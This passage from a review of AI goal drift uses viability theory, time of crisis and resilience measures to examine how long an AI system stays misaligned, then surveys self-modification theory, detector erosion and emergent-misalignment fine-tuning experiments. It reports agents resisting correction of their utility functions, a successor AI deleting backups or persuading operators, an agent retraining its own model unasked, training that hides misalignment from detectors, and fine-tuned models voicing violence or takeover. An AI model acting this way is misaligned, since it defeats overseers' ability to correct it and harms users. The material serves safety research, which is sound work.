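| 0.30 | 1.16 | 3.61 |
| 0.35 | 1.19 | 6.61 |
| 0.37 or more | above 1.2 | no return |

Tripling the delay from 0.10 to 0.30 makes the excursion more than five times as long. In the earlier formula for the chance of an irreversible act, P = 1 − exp(−rT), T is the total time outside, including both the delay and the recovery.

### Time of crisis

Doyen and Saint-Pierre (1997), in *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis*, turned this duration into a measure of how badly a system violates its limits. The time of crisis of a starting state is the least total time that the system must spend outside the acceptable set K if its operators choose the best controls. Bayen and Pfeiffer (2019), in *Second-order analysis for the time crisis problem*, write it as

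θ(x₀) = inf over controls of ∫ 1[x(t) outside K] dt,

where the bracket equals 1 while the system is outside K and 0 while it is inside. With a maximum correction of 0.6, the time of crisis is zero from any state up to 1, about 1.39 from 1.1, and infinite from 1.2 upwards.

Doyen and Saint-Pierre's main result is that a method for computing viability kernels can also compute the time of crisis if one variable, z, is added as a budget of time. The budget falls by one unit per unit of time while the system is outside K, stays constant while it is inside, and must never drop below zero. A system at 1.1 can return to K before a budget of 1.5 runs out, but not before a budget of 1.2 does. The viability kernel of the enlarged problem consists of the pairs (x, z) in which z is at least the time of crisis at x. Adding z gives the computational grid one more dimension.

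The best controls are also hard to find, because the quantity inside the integral jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of K, and the standard methods of optimal control assume no such jump. In *Penalty function method for the minimal time crisis problem*, Boumaza, Bayen and Rapaport (2021) replace the jump with a steep ramp and prove that the minimum of the resulting integral approaches the true minimum time of crisis as the ramp steepens.

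In one of their test cases, a point moves around a circle at an angular speed that the controller can set between 1 and 3 radians per time unit, and half of the circle lies outside K. The best strategy for minimising the time of crisis over the chosen period, which they call myopic, is to go as fast as possible outside K and as slowly as possible inside. The point still leaves K on every lap, spending 1.05 time units outside and 3.14 inside.

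An operator might instead aim to get the system into the viability kernel as soon as possible, since from there it can remain acceptable for good. This can require different controls from minimising the time of crisis. *Viability analysis and minimal time problems for the Lotka-Volterra prey-predator model* considers a prey population that managers want to keep above a threshold. For a large set of starting points, the controls that reach the kernel soonest leave the prey below the threshold for longer than the controls that minimise the time of crisis. By analogy, the fastest way to achieve a lasting repair of an AI system's goals may leave the system with unacceptable goals for longer than necessary.

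### Resilience and recovery time

Time of crisis applies to a system that is already in trouble, but ecologists have also used it to judge beforehand how much trouble a system can absorb. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, defines resilience as the inverse of the lowest cost of restoring a desired property within a set period, starting from the worst state into which the largest disturbance that managers expect could push the system. Resilience is therefore infinite if the system never loses the property, and zero if no available control can restore it in time.

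This example uses time of crisis as the cost, keeps the maximum correction at 0.6, and assumes that a single bad update can raise misalignment by up to 0.2. A system at 0.7 has infinite resilience, because even the worst update takes it only to 0.9, where operators can hold it. A system at 0.9 could reach 1.1, which gives a time of crisis of 1.39 and a resilience of 1/1.39, or about 0.72. A system at 1.0 could reach 1.2, from which it cannot return, so its resilience is zero. All three systems are acceptable before the update. With a maximum correction of 0.3 there would be no middle case, because operators could not recover a system after an update took it past 0.6.

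Martin applies the definition to the kind of phosphorus-polluted lake that Alvarez and colleagues studied. Phosphorus that settles in the sediment returns to the water, and the process accelerates as the concentration rises. The outcome depends on how quickly the lake loses phosphorus. In the reversible version, lowering the input from farms always brings the lake back. In the hysteretic version, farmers have to cut their input well below the level at which the lake turned murky before it recovers. In the irreversible version, the lake stays murky even if the input falls to zero. An AI system that has altered its own correction process would resemble the hysteretic or irreversible lake, because undoing the original cause would not be enough to restore it.

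De Lara (2018) argues in *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* that a definition of resilience should apply to the whole course of events, including the controls, instead of checking separately whether each state is acceptable. A recovery regime is a set of acceptable courses of events that operators can define to suit their needs. For example, a regime might allow at most two departures from the acceptable region, or require that the chance of ever leaving it is at most 5%. A resilient strategy is a rule for choosing controls that keeps the course of events within the regime, using only what the operator knows at the time.

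De Lara also separates time of crisis from recovery time, which is the first moment after which the system stays acceptable for good. In the example with the notes, the time of crisis is 2.06 and the recovery time is 2.18. They are close because the agent leaves early and only once. The point on the circle spends 1.05 time units outside per lap, but its recovery time is infinite because it leaves again on every lap. An agent that keeps picking up a bad goal every few days and losing it within minutes also has an infinite recovery time. Its total time outside over a month may be small even though the fault has not been repaired.

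De Lara acknowledges that because the framework's definition covers so many kinds of recovery, it provides no general method for computing the resilient strategies.

### A region the system must never enter

Time of crisis weights every moment outside the acceptable set equally, however far outside the system is. Minimising it can therefore lead operators to choose a short, severe excursion over a longer, milder one.

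Suppose that the operators of the agent with the bad notes can halve the speed at which it works through them. Each unit of notes still adds 5 to x, so the equations become

dx/dt = −x + 5y

dy/dt = −y,

and from the same starting point x(t) = 5t exp(−t). The agent now spends 2.28 time units outside the acceptable set, compared with 2.06 at full speed, but its misalignment peaks at 1.84 instead of 2.5. If operators compare the two plans by time of crisis, they will choose full speed. Now suppose that an agent whose misalignment reaches 2 sends patients' files to outsiders. The plan with the shorter excursion is the one in which that happens.

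One remedy is to add a second boundary outside the first. The system is acceptable while it stays inside the first boundary. Between the two, it is in an excursion that operators want to keep short. It must never cross the second, even if doing so would save time. The problem is then to minimise time outside the first boundary using only plans that never cross the second. If no such plan exists, the minimum time is taken to be infinite.

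The matching idea in viability theory is the capture basin, the set of states from which a system can reach a target in finite time. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) covers the case with no limits along the way, so any route to the target counts. *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021) requires the system to stay within its limits throughout. Suppose the agent starts at x = 0 and runs at full speed, and the target is lasting acceptability. Without limits, the capture basin includes every value of y, because misalignment always dies away eventually. With a forbidden region from 2 upwards, it includes only values of y below 0.8. Halving the agent's speed raises that bound to about 1.09, so the basin then includes the starting value of 1.

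Engineers call this kind of problem reach-avoid analysis. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) presents a method that never overestimates the set of safe starting states, at any grid resolution. The method also computes the margin by which each state meets the requirement, which gives an operator more information than a yes or no.

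Two cost functions in Martin's lake model show how forbidding a region differs from penalizing it very heavily. The first gives an infinite cost to any plan in which the farms operate at a loss, even briefly. The best plan is then to reduce the phosphorus input as fast as possible to the lowest level at which the farms break even, and to hold it there. The second puts a finite penalty on the farms' losses. The best plan then cuts the input below the break-even level for a while, because the lake clears sooner, and raises it again afterwards. With a finite penalty, the best plan can therefore include crossing the limit, which is reasonable when the limit protects a farm's profits but less so when it protects the only copy of a medical record.

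Operators can also include harm to the world in the state. In the clinic example, they could add a variable that starts at 0 and changes to 1 when a patient's file leaves the building, and count a situation as acceptable only while the variable is 0. Since no control can change it back, a single leak makes the time of crisis infinite, even if the assistant's goals recover within seconds. The time of crisis fails to reflect a catastrophe only if the acceptable set is defined by goals alone.

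This approach has two drawbacks. First, nearly everything an agent does is irreversible in some sense, even sending a routine e-mail, so somebody has to decide which acts to forbid. Second, once every available plan carries an infinite penalty, the measure can no longer rank them. If one leak has become unavoidable, operators still have good reason to prevent a hundred, so they also need a finite measure of damage to use after the hard limit has failed.

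### Systems that adjust their own goals

So far we have assumed that the right goal stays fixed. In a changing environment, a system may need to revise its goal, and the same delays then affect the revision. In *Allostatic Control Systems*, Nguy (2026) studies controllers with two loops. A fast loop pursues the current goal, such as an alarm threshold or a service target, and a slow loop decides whether to change that goal. The name comes from allostasis, the physiological idea that a body stays stable by changing its regulatory targets as demands on it change.

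Nguy proposes a condition on timing:

T_r ≤ T_m < T_e.

T_r is the time the system takes to recover after a change of goal, T_m is the time evidence takes to mature, and T_e is the time for which the environment stays the same. If operators judge the evidence before the system has recovered, they may mistake the after-effects of the last change for a reason to make another. In the notes example, operators who delete the remaining notes at the peak and test the agent half a time unit later will find it still outside the acceptable set, and may wrongly conclude that the deletion failed. If the environment changes before the evidence matures, the system adjusts to conditions that no longer exist.

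Nguy tested one version of the idea in a simulation, after registering the hypotheses and success criteria in advance. A program received a score for each case and acted if the score reached a threshold, which served as its goal. The best threshold depended on the share of cases that called for action, which was 35% for the first 1,000 decisions, then 15%, then 65%, then 35% again. The program received the right answer for about three-quarters of the cases, each after a random delay.

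One controller followed a maturity rule. It divided decisions into groups of 50 and adjusted the threshold using only groups in which at least 70% of the answers were known. It used each group once, oldest first, and discarded stale groups. A second controller made the same kind of adjustment from whatever recent answers it had. Over 100 paired runs, the average loss from errors was 1.51% higher with the maturity rule than with the second controller, whereas success required a reduction of at least 3%. The maturity rule did worse in 71 runs, better in 24 and equally well in five. Its average loss was also higher than with a fixed threshold.

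Lateness is the most likely explanation. After the first change in the environment, the controller with the maturity rule failed to get near the new best threshold within 1,000 decisions in 94 of the 100 runs. The second controller failed in 81. Nguy also calculated that a controller with perfect knowledge and the same limits on movement would have cut costs relative to the second controller by about 5% with no delay, by 1.6% with a delay of 100 decisions, and not at all with a delay of 150.

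The rule failed although the evidence seems to have been available in time. By Nguy's calculation, a typical group had enough known answers about 200 decisions after it began, and each environment lasted 1,000 decisions. But the controller still had to work through older groups, and it could move the threshold by only 0.01 every 50 decisions, so the first adjustment needed at least another 300 decisions. Nguy describes the timing condition as a screening heuristic that does not guarantee stability, and concludes that the time that matters runs from the first evidence until the correction takes effect.

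A stricter rule requiring 90% of the answers did not help, and the controller left the threshold unchanged at nearly all of its 79 opportunities to adjust it. In a separate control test, the controller adjusted its threshold even though the scores contained no information about the right answer, so waiting for evidence to mature did not prevent it from acting on noise. These results come from one simulated threshold and one combination of rules, and Nguy did not test which rule caused the harm. They count against the assumption that waiting for more complete evidence is automatically the cautious choice.

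Waiting is hardest to defend when harm is irreversible. Nguy's own criteria for using such a controller require some sign of trouble before the damage is complete, which excludes cases where evidence arrives only after an irreparable failure. In those cases, the limits have to be in place before any evidence exists.

For the remaining cases, Nguy suggests checking whether correction closes the gap faster than continued operation widens it, a stricter test that has not yet been tried. In the one-variable example, under the same full correction of 0.6, a system at 1.1 moves back towards the acceptable set at 0.05 per time unit, while a system at 1.25 moves away at 0.025. Nguy proposes that a system which cannot close the gap in time should not carry on with ordinary adjustments merely because each one is within its permitted limits.

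## Theory and simulation: agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that can rewrite itself may have its own reason to keep its goals as they are. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions still pursue them. A chess-playing agent, for example, would refuse an edit that made it stop caring about chess, since the edited version would win fewer games.

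If Omohundro is right, an agent with acceptable goals will not deliberately begin an excursion. It may still enter one through a change it did not choose or foresee, such as a corrupted memory. The argument applies to whatever goals an agent has at the time, so an agent already in an excursion has the same reason to preserve its wrong goals.

### When self-modification is harmless

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. At each step, their agent chooses an action and also decides what it will be at the next step. It can replace its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, or its utility function, which scores what happens on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum

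u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …,

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the scores at successive steps. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later scores less weight. What the agent does to itself depends on how it estimates this sum.

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then. In the paper's example, such an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It does so, stops caring about chess, and then only needs to keep anyone from restoring the old function. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, no matter what it modifies. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts how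 its modified self would behave. It leaves the bug alone because, with a utility function that always returned 1, it would play worse chess.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are equally good by the original utility function. The proof assumes that the agent foresees the effects of each modification and always chooses the best option. It also assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend directly on the modifications. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. A later policy may respond terribly to other situations, which would matter if an outsider brought one about.

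Under the theorem, an agent would also preserve a utility function that its designers got wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to change its utility function, and that an agent meant to learn its values gradually from people would prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning. An agent that preserves its current goals would therefore avoid starting an excursion, but it would also keep its operators from ending one.

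### Small errors that grow

No real agent always finds the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent whose choices at the start may fall short of the best achievable sum by up to ε. They prove that, at step t, its expected loss from then on can be as large as the smaller of

ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ),

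and that some agents come close to this limit. The second quantity is the value of a perfect future, so an agent that loses that much has lost everything.

Suppose the allowance is ε = 0.1 and the discount factor is γ = 0.9, which makes a perfect future worth 10. At every step, the agent replaces itself with a slightly different successor. The first 44 versions always act correctly, and the 45th and all later versions always act wrongly. At step 1, the discounted loss is 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, which is within the allowance. It rises to 0.98 at step 23 and to the full 10 at step 45. Until then, each successor's expected loss is about 1.11 times that of the version it replaces.

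The first version of the agent gives little weight to a distant disaster, and later versions inherit the disaster as it comes closer. The agent does not make a new error of 0.1 at each step. Heavier discounting speeds up the deterioration. With lighter discounting (γ = 0.99) and the same ε, the worst case arrives after nearly 700 steps instead of 45.

Errors in knowledge do not compound in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly, but whose utility function is wrong by up to ε at every step, protects its slightly wrong goals as faithfully as a perfect agent would protect the right ones. It loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and this limit stays the same over time. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.2.

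These worst cases rule out a general guarantee but do not show that typical agents deteriorate. The model also lets the agent modify itself in any way at any time, and nobody can correct it. However, the limit on expected loss applies only to the average over possible histories. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, an agent may adopt a successor that fails completely in a situation with a 1% chance of arising, because 1% of the resulting loss of 9 is 0.09, which is below ε.

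A forum post, *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification*, describes a simpler way for concessions to accumulate. An agent is confident that it can safely weaken a constraint to 95% of its strength in exchange for better performance. Its successor, which cares slightly less about the constraint, reasons the same way and weakens it by another 5%, to 90.25% of the original. After 14 such rounds, the constraint is below half its original strength. One commenter objects that almost any AI would be keen to avoid such drift. The author replies that an agent at or slightly above human level could still misjudge how a small change would affect its later decisions. Comparing every version with the original, instead of with its immediate predecessor, would prevent this particular kind of drift.

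### Ten thousand modifications

Even if the agent and its operators check each modification carefully, a small chance of failure adds up. If each modification has a chance p of causing an excursion, independently of the others, the chance of at least one excursion in n modifications is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each modification independently has a 0.01% chance of causing a goal excursion, an assumed figure, the chance of at least one excursion is about 9.5% after 1,000 modifications and 63% after 10,000. If one hidden flaw instead decided the outcome of every modification, the overall chance could be as low as 0.01%.

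Recovery reduces the risk of a lasting failure. If operators detect and reverse each excursion with 99% probability, again independently, the chance that at least one persists after 10,000 modifications falls from 63% to about 1%. An average of one excursion would still occur, and it may do something irreversible before operators correct it.

Alternatively, operators can demand more of each successive modification. Suppose that they allow the kth modification a failure chance of at most

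a/(k(k + 1)).

Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these allowances add up to less than a, however many modifications there are. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays below a even if the failures are not independent. With a = 1%, the first modification is allowed a 0.5% chance of failure, the tenth about 0.009%, and the 10,000th about one in ten billion.

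Verifying such small allowances takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p, operators need roughly 3/p tests without a failure, or about 30 billion for the 10,000th modification. If they commit in advance to stopping after 10,000 modifications, they can give each one an equal allowance of one in a million, which takes about three million tests per modification. If an agent may keep modifying itself indefinitely, operators eventually have to replace testing with proof, permit only changes whose safety is much easier to establish, or refuse further changes.

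### Useful edits that damage learning

Another approach is to limit in advance what the agent can become. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows why a system that learns from data needs such a limit. The paper examines whether an agent can still learn reliably after editing itself, if it accepts only edits that it can prove immediately increase its utility.

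The answer depends on capacity, usually measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples for which a family of rules can fit every possible combination of yes and no answers. For example, a rule that answers "no" below a single cut-off and "yes" above it can fit either answer for one number. It cannot fit "yes" for a smaller number and "no" for a larger one, so the capacity of this family is 1. Each extra cut-off at which the answer may switch adds 1. An agent that keeps adding cut-offs to fit its records better will eventually be able to fit 1,000 randomly assigned answers perfectly, so a perfect fit to 1,000 real records will then give no assurance about the next one.

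Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps its general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if there is a fixed upper limit on the capacity of every version it can reach. Without that limit, a series of edits that each increase utility can make a learnable task unlearnable. An agent that doesn't value capacity for its own sake can still lose the guarantee if its rule for accepting edits permits ones that increase capacity.

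Wang and colleagues' remedy has two gates. An edit must reduce the error on separate validation data by more than a set margin, and the new version must stay under a capacity limit fixed before anyone looks at that data. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount τ. This probability does not fall as edits accumulate, and the allowed chance of failure need not be split among them, because the statistical bound covers every version under the capacity limit at once. In their simulation, the agent with two gates accepted a few early edits and then stopped, while agents without the gates kept changing and did worse on new data.

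The drawback is that the agent eventually stops improving. Since the error lies between 0 and 1, an agent with τ = 0.01 can accept at most 100 edits. The proof also assumes that all data come from one unchanging source, which is rarely true of a system that learns during use.

The theorem is about learning rather than goals, so an agent could pass both gates while learning a harmful task very accurately. It is relevant to excursions because retraining is also learning. If an agent's edits to itself let it fit any set of corrections without generalising from them, it may pass every example the operators show it and still misbehave elsewhere.

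### Second thoughts and the way back

An agent may also change its goals by thinking about them. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent's plans as a stack, with its broadest aims at the top and its current task at the bottom. The clinic's assistant might have "serve patients as the clinic intends" at the top, "clear tonight's enquiries" below it and "answer this ticket" at the bottom. When a plan runs into trouble, the agent has to decide how far up the stack to reconsider.

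Lucassen and colleagues propose that an efficient agent would step back exactly when replanning from some level, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. An agent that steps back sooner wastes time working out the same plan again, while one that waits longer wastes time on a plan it will abandon. They therefore expect agents to follow this rule more closely as they get better at long tasks.

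The rule also applies to the agent's top-level goal. Suppose an agent serves patients only because it has never asked whether it should, and would drop the aim if it did. Dropping the aim would change its next action, so the rule requires it to ask. Its behaviour may then change abruptly, even though it passed every earlier alignment test. The same questioning could also end an excursion, if the agent examines the wrong goal and rejects it.

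The experiments in the paper are now mainly of historical interest, because they used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The researchers had both models start solving quadratic equations with a method that would not work, then interrupted them to ask whether they should change method. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes as it approached the point where it did change, but GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. The researchers also looked for circular preferences among cards in the game Dominion, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had fewer of these than GPT-3.5-turbo, and it chose to remove each one the researchers pointed out. This is evidence that the more capable model revised inconsistent preferences more readily, but preferences about playing cards are very different from an agent's highest aims.

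Whether a changed agent would change back is a separate matter. The legal scholar Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI. In his example, an AI rewarded for making paper clips has come to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value that instead. The original would want to stop the successor from using up metal on casting, so the successor has good reason to destroy the original first.

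Salib does not discuss temporary changes of goal, but the reasoning extends to them. Restoring the original would mean less casting, so even a backup file of the original is a threat to the successor. An agent whose goals have temporarily changed might likewise delete the backup that could restore its old goals, or persuade its operators that the new goals are an improvement.

Salib himself concludes that an AI would hold back from improving itself. He thinks it will be able to recognise this danger before it can improve itself, and will be able to improve itself before it can align a successor. Two experiments described earlier show little sign of such caution. Irregular's coding agent retrained its own underlying model without being asked, and the smaller model in the study by Fan and colleagues submitted an edit that its own tests had not supported. But neither experiment gave the agent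 a reason to think its goals were at stake, so they are weak evidence against his conclusion.

### Selection for slow drift

Clymer and colleagues used two toy models to explore how drift and detection interact over many modifications. Under their alignment drift hypothesis, repeated modification makes aligned systems misaligned, even if developers select for alignment with fixed, imperfect tests.

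In the first model, 10,000 agents start out aligned. Each has its own chance of becoming misaligned at any step, and each is either detectable or undetectable if that happens. At every step, the simulation removes detectable misaligned agents and replaces them with aligned ones, whose traits it draws from the current population. Undetectable misaligned agents stay in the population, so they accumulate.

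Undetectably misaligned agents accumulate slowly. Agents that drift quickly tend to be caught early, so the remaining population drifts more and more slowly. After ten steps, most of the remaining agents take more than ten steps to drift, and after 20 steps, most take more than 20. The aligned share of the population falls with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it drops about as much between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between steps 10 and 20. But if few agents drift slowly to begin with, selection takes longer to favour them, and more undetectable misalignment builds up in the meantime.

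Every excursion in this model either ends at the next removal or never ends, because an undetectable agent has no way to return. The model therefore describes how lasting misalignment builds up in a population, but not how long a temporary episode might last.

### How training wears out a detector

The second model follows a single system as training adjusts its capability, its alignment and two properties of the detector that measures its alignment. The detector's reading is the true alignment plus a bias, capped at 1, with some random noise. Training rewards capability and a high reading, and occasionally lowers alignment slightly.

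In a simple example without noise, alignment starts at 1 and the bias at 0. A nudge lowers alignment to 0.9, and the detector reads 0.9. Because alignment and bias contribute equally to the reading, gradient descent raises each by 0.05. The detector reads 1 again, but true alignment is only 0.95, because the increase in bias hides half of the damage. After ten such rounds, true alignment is 0.5 and the detector still reads 1.

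Noise gradually degrades the detector even if nothing pushes the system towards misalignment. The reading can't exceed 1, so random errors can only lower a perfectly aligned system's score, and training can raise the score again by increasing the bias.

When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for biasing the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. A real model might face such a penalty if the detector relied on internal representations that the model also needed for tasks such as writing code, because distorting them would make it worse at those tasks.

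This kind of erosion requires training on the detector's output, so operators who use a detector only to raise an alarm or trigger a rollback avoid it. But if they keep retraining and rolling back until the alarm stays silent, they select for systems that the detector misses, as in the population model.

Clymer and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that drift of this kind affects current models. The hypothesis assumes that there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and that training can move a model gradually from one to the other without losing performance. Nobody has shown either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose developers did not train it to be harmless or honest, mostly produced benign reasoning. The misalignment they had seen in other models looked more like characters from the training text, or behaviour that training had rewarded, than like goals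 the models had arrived at by chance. Their own small fine-tuning test was inconclusive.

They also cite contrary evidence. Training against lie detectors has made them less effective, and Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that alignment training might have taught the model to hide misalignment better. That model dates from September 2025, so their doubts concern systems more than a year old, and they leave open whether the hypothesis will hold for more powerful ones.

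### Stored copies and redundancy

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most optimistic case for stable goals. It argues that once AI can do everything people can, an institution run by AI systems could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. Digital error correction can preserve a description of the goals, or an entire artificial mind, without losing any information, and copies in many places protect it against local accidents.

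A perfect record does not stop the running systems from drifting, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that drift will be hard to rule out if AI systems, like people, store their values in a messy mix of habits and intuitions. They propose that, for an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to know. For routine work, it would frequently reset systems to a well-tested state. For tasks that require long memory, systems with less accumulated experience would supervise the one doing the work and block catastrophic actions.

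Many copies with slightly different experiences could also vote on a decision. If each of five copies has a 1% chance of being wrong, and they err independently, the chance of a wrong majority is about one in 100,000. If all five have read the same corrupted file, that chance may still be 1%. Finnveden and colleagues therefore recommend voting as a guard against drift that is effectively random.

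Frequent resets limit how long an excursion can last. If the clinic restored its assistant from a clean copy every hour, the note about open tickets could have misdirected it for at most an hour instead of ten. But the assistant would lose everything useful it had learned in that hour, and the reset would fail if the assistant could alter the clean copy or the schedule.

Goertzel (2026), in *Goals That Grow Back*, proposes building the redundancy into the agent. If someone deletes the statement of a goal, the agent reconstructs it from related memories, judgements and habits. Summarising a longer mathematical paper, Goertzel reports that total drift stays bounded if the repair between changes outweighs the disruption from the next one. For example, suppose each change moves an agent 0.3 away from its goals. If repair halves the distance before the next change, the distance never exceeds 0.6.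 If repair removes only 0.2 each time, the distance passes 1 at the ninth change.

No experiments have tested this design yet. It poses an obvious risk to recovery, because a bad goal that had spread through an agent's memories could grow back too. If that had happened at the clinic, deleting the note would not have been enough.

### Anchors in a changing world

All these methods hold a system to its earlier goals, which is a mistake if the right goals have changed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated this problem for people who rely on personal AI assistants. Each assistant keeps a model of its user's values and draws the user towards it, while experience draws the user towards the values that suit current conditions. For a single user and assistant, the equations are

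dv/dt = α(m − v) + w(e − v)

dm/dt = λ(v − m),

where v is the user's values, m the assistant's model of them and e the values that suit the environment. The strength of the anchor is α, the speed at which the user learns from experience is w, and the speed at which the assistant updates its model is λ.

In one simulation, a shock changed the environment after 30 of 150 steps. A weakly anchored population (α = 0.1) was far from the new norms at first but recovered quickly, while a strongly anchored one (α = 0.5) remained far from them. Members of the strongly anchored population kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants still agreed with them.

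In the equations for one pair, the gap eventually closes even under a strong anchor if the environment stays still after the shock, although Tomašev and colleagues describe the strongly anchored population as trapped. With the paper's default values of 0.05 for w and 0.1 for λ, about 6% of the gap remains 120 steps after the shock under the weak anchor, and 37% under the strong one. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the gap remaining under the strong anchor to about 5%. This agrees with the simulations, in which faster updating by the assistant greatly reduced the disadvantage of a strong anchor.

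The simulation is about human values, but its equations also suggest what would happen to an agent anchored to a stored copy of its original goals. If the copy never changes, λ = 0 and the gap never closes. The weakly anchored agent stays two-thirds of the way back towards the old goals, and the strongly anchored one stays 91% of the way back. Operators want this after a bad update, but it is harmful after a legitimate change in what people need.

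An anchor that follows the agent's current goals doesn't solve the problem, because it would follow wrong goals just as readily. If it moves a tenth of the way towards those goals at each step, it absorbs more than half of a persistent wrong goal after seven steps. If it moves half of the way, it absorbs half in a single step. Updates to the anchor therefore have to come from people outside the agent who can distinguish a change in their own goals from a change in the agent's.

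## Experiments: how fast models go wrong and whether they recover

The worked examples so far used invented growth rates and delays. Experiments on language models have measured some, but nearly all of these experiments record how a model answers or acts in a test, not what its goals are. In some experiments, researchers change the model's weights by training it further, while in others only the text the model works from changes, such as its record of earlier actions.

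### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model trains on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks with insecure answers. The model's answers to unrelated questions then included statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world, neither of which appeared in its training data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced this result and ran the experiment on 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters.

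The researchers trained each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code in about 40 steps, adjusting the weights once every 128 examples. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little, they also trained a second copy on secure code, and counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure copy did significantly worse. The test was 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. In DeepSeek-V3.1's completions, the speaker ended the friendship after the model was trained on secure code, but threatened the person with a gun after it was trained on insecure code. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored three completions of each sentence from 0 to 10. On 100 sample completions, it agreed only moderately with a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

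Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others did so in one of their two runs. Those first two models each have more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect generally grew with model size.

### The order in which bad behaviour appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment up to step 8, after about 1,000 examples, although by then it had learned at least 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. In the other affected runs, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came between steps 12 and 36. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models and did so much earlier, at about 39% progress on average, compared with 93% for code.

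Developers who fine-tune a model once can stop before it becomes misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs on code, they could have done so and still kept at least 90% of the task performance. A system that learns continually has no final step, so it may train past the safe point without anyone deciding that it should. Even the checkpoints classed as aligned may be slightly misaligned, because a shift counted only if it was statistically significant.

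Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested it at every second training step. They used about 10,000 medical or 7,400 mathematical examples, with correct, mildly bad and strongly bad versions of each set. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for fabricated facts and for malice. On the bad medical data, fabrication began to rise at step 2 and malice between steps 14 and 16. By step 20, malice had reached 31 on the mild version and 47 on the strong one. On the bad mathematical data, fabrication rose above 60 but malice stayed near zero, so fabrication does not reliably predict malice.

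Park and colleagues propose fabrication as an early warning of malice and say it appears 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, earlier. The onset times they report imply a lead of only 12 to 14 steps, so it would be safer to design any alarm based on fabrication around the shorter figure. They did not test whether stopping or correcting the training when fabrication appeared would have prevented the malice.

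### Sudden or gradual

A sudden change leaves operators less time to respond than a gradual one, but a scoring rule can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose all of a model's answers start with an alignment score of 90 out of 100 and lose one point at every training step. If researchers count an answer as misaligned when it scores below 30, the share of misaligned answers stays at zero for 60 steps and then jumps to 100%.

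Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used a threshold of this kind and also looked for a sudden change in the weights. Earlier work had found that the direction of the weight changes turned sharply as a model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn at about step 200 of the first training phase but not in later phases, and it did not consistently coincide with misbehaviour.

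Results from average scores, which have no threshold, are mixed. DeepSeek-V3.1's average hardly moved until step 8, then fell sharply. *Emergent Misalignment* describes the change in its smaller model as gradual, although malice climbed from its onset to 31 or 47 within about six steps. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' error on the narrow task with their harmlessness on general questions. Error and harmlessness generally fell together in two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model that learned the task equally well and stayed much better aligned. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly finished but clean checkpoints that Schreiber and Goldstein found. Zhang and colleagues note that the relationship fluctuated more once the error was small, which may explain the discrepancy.

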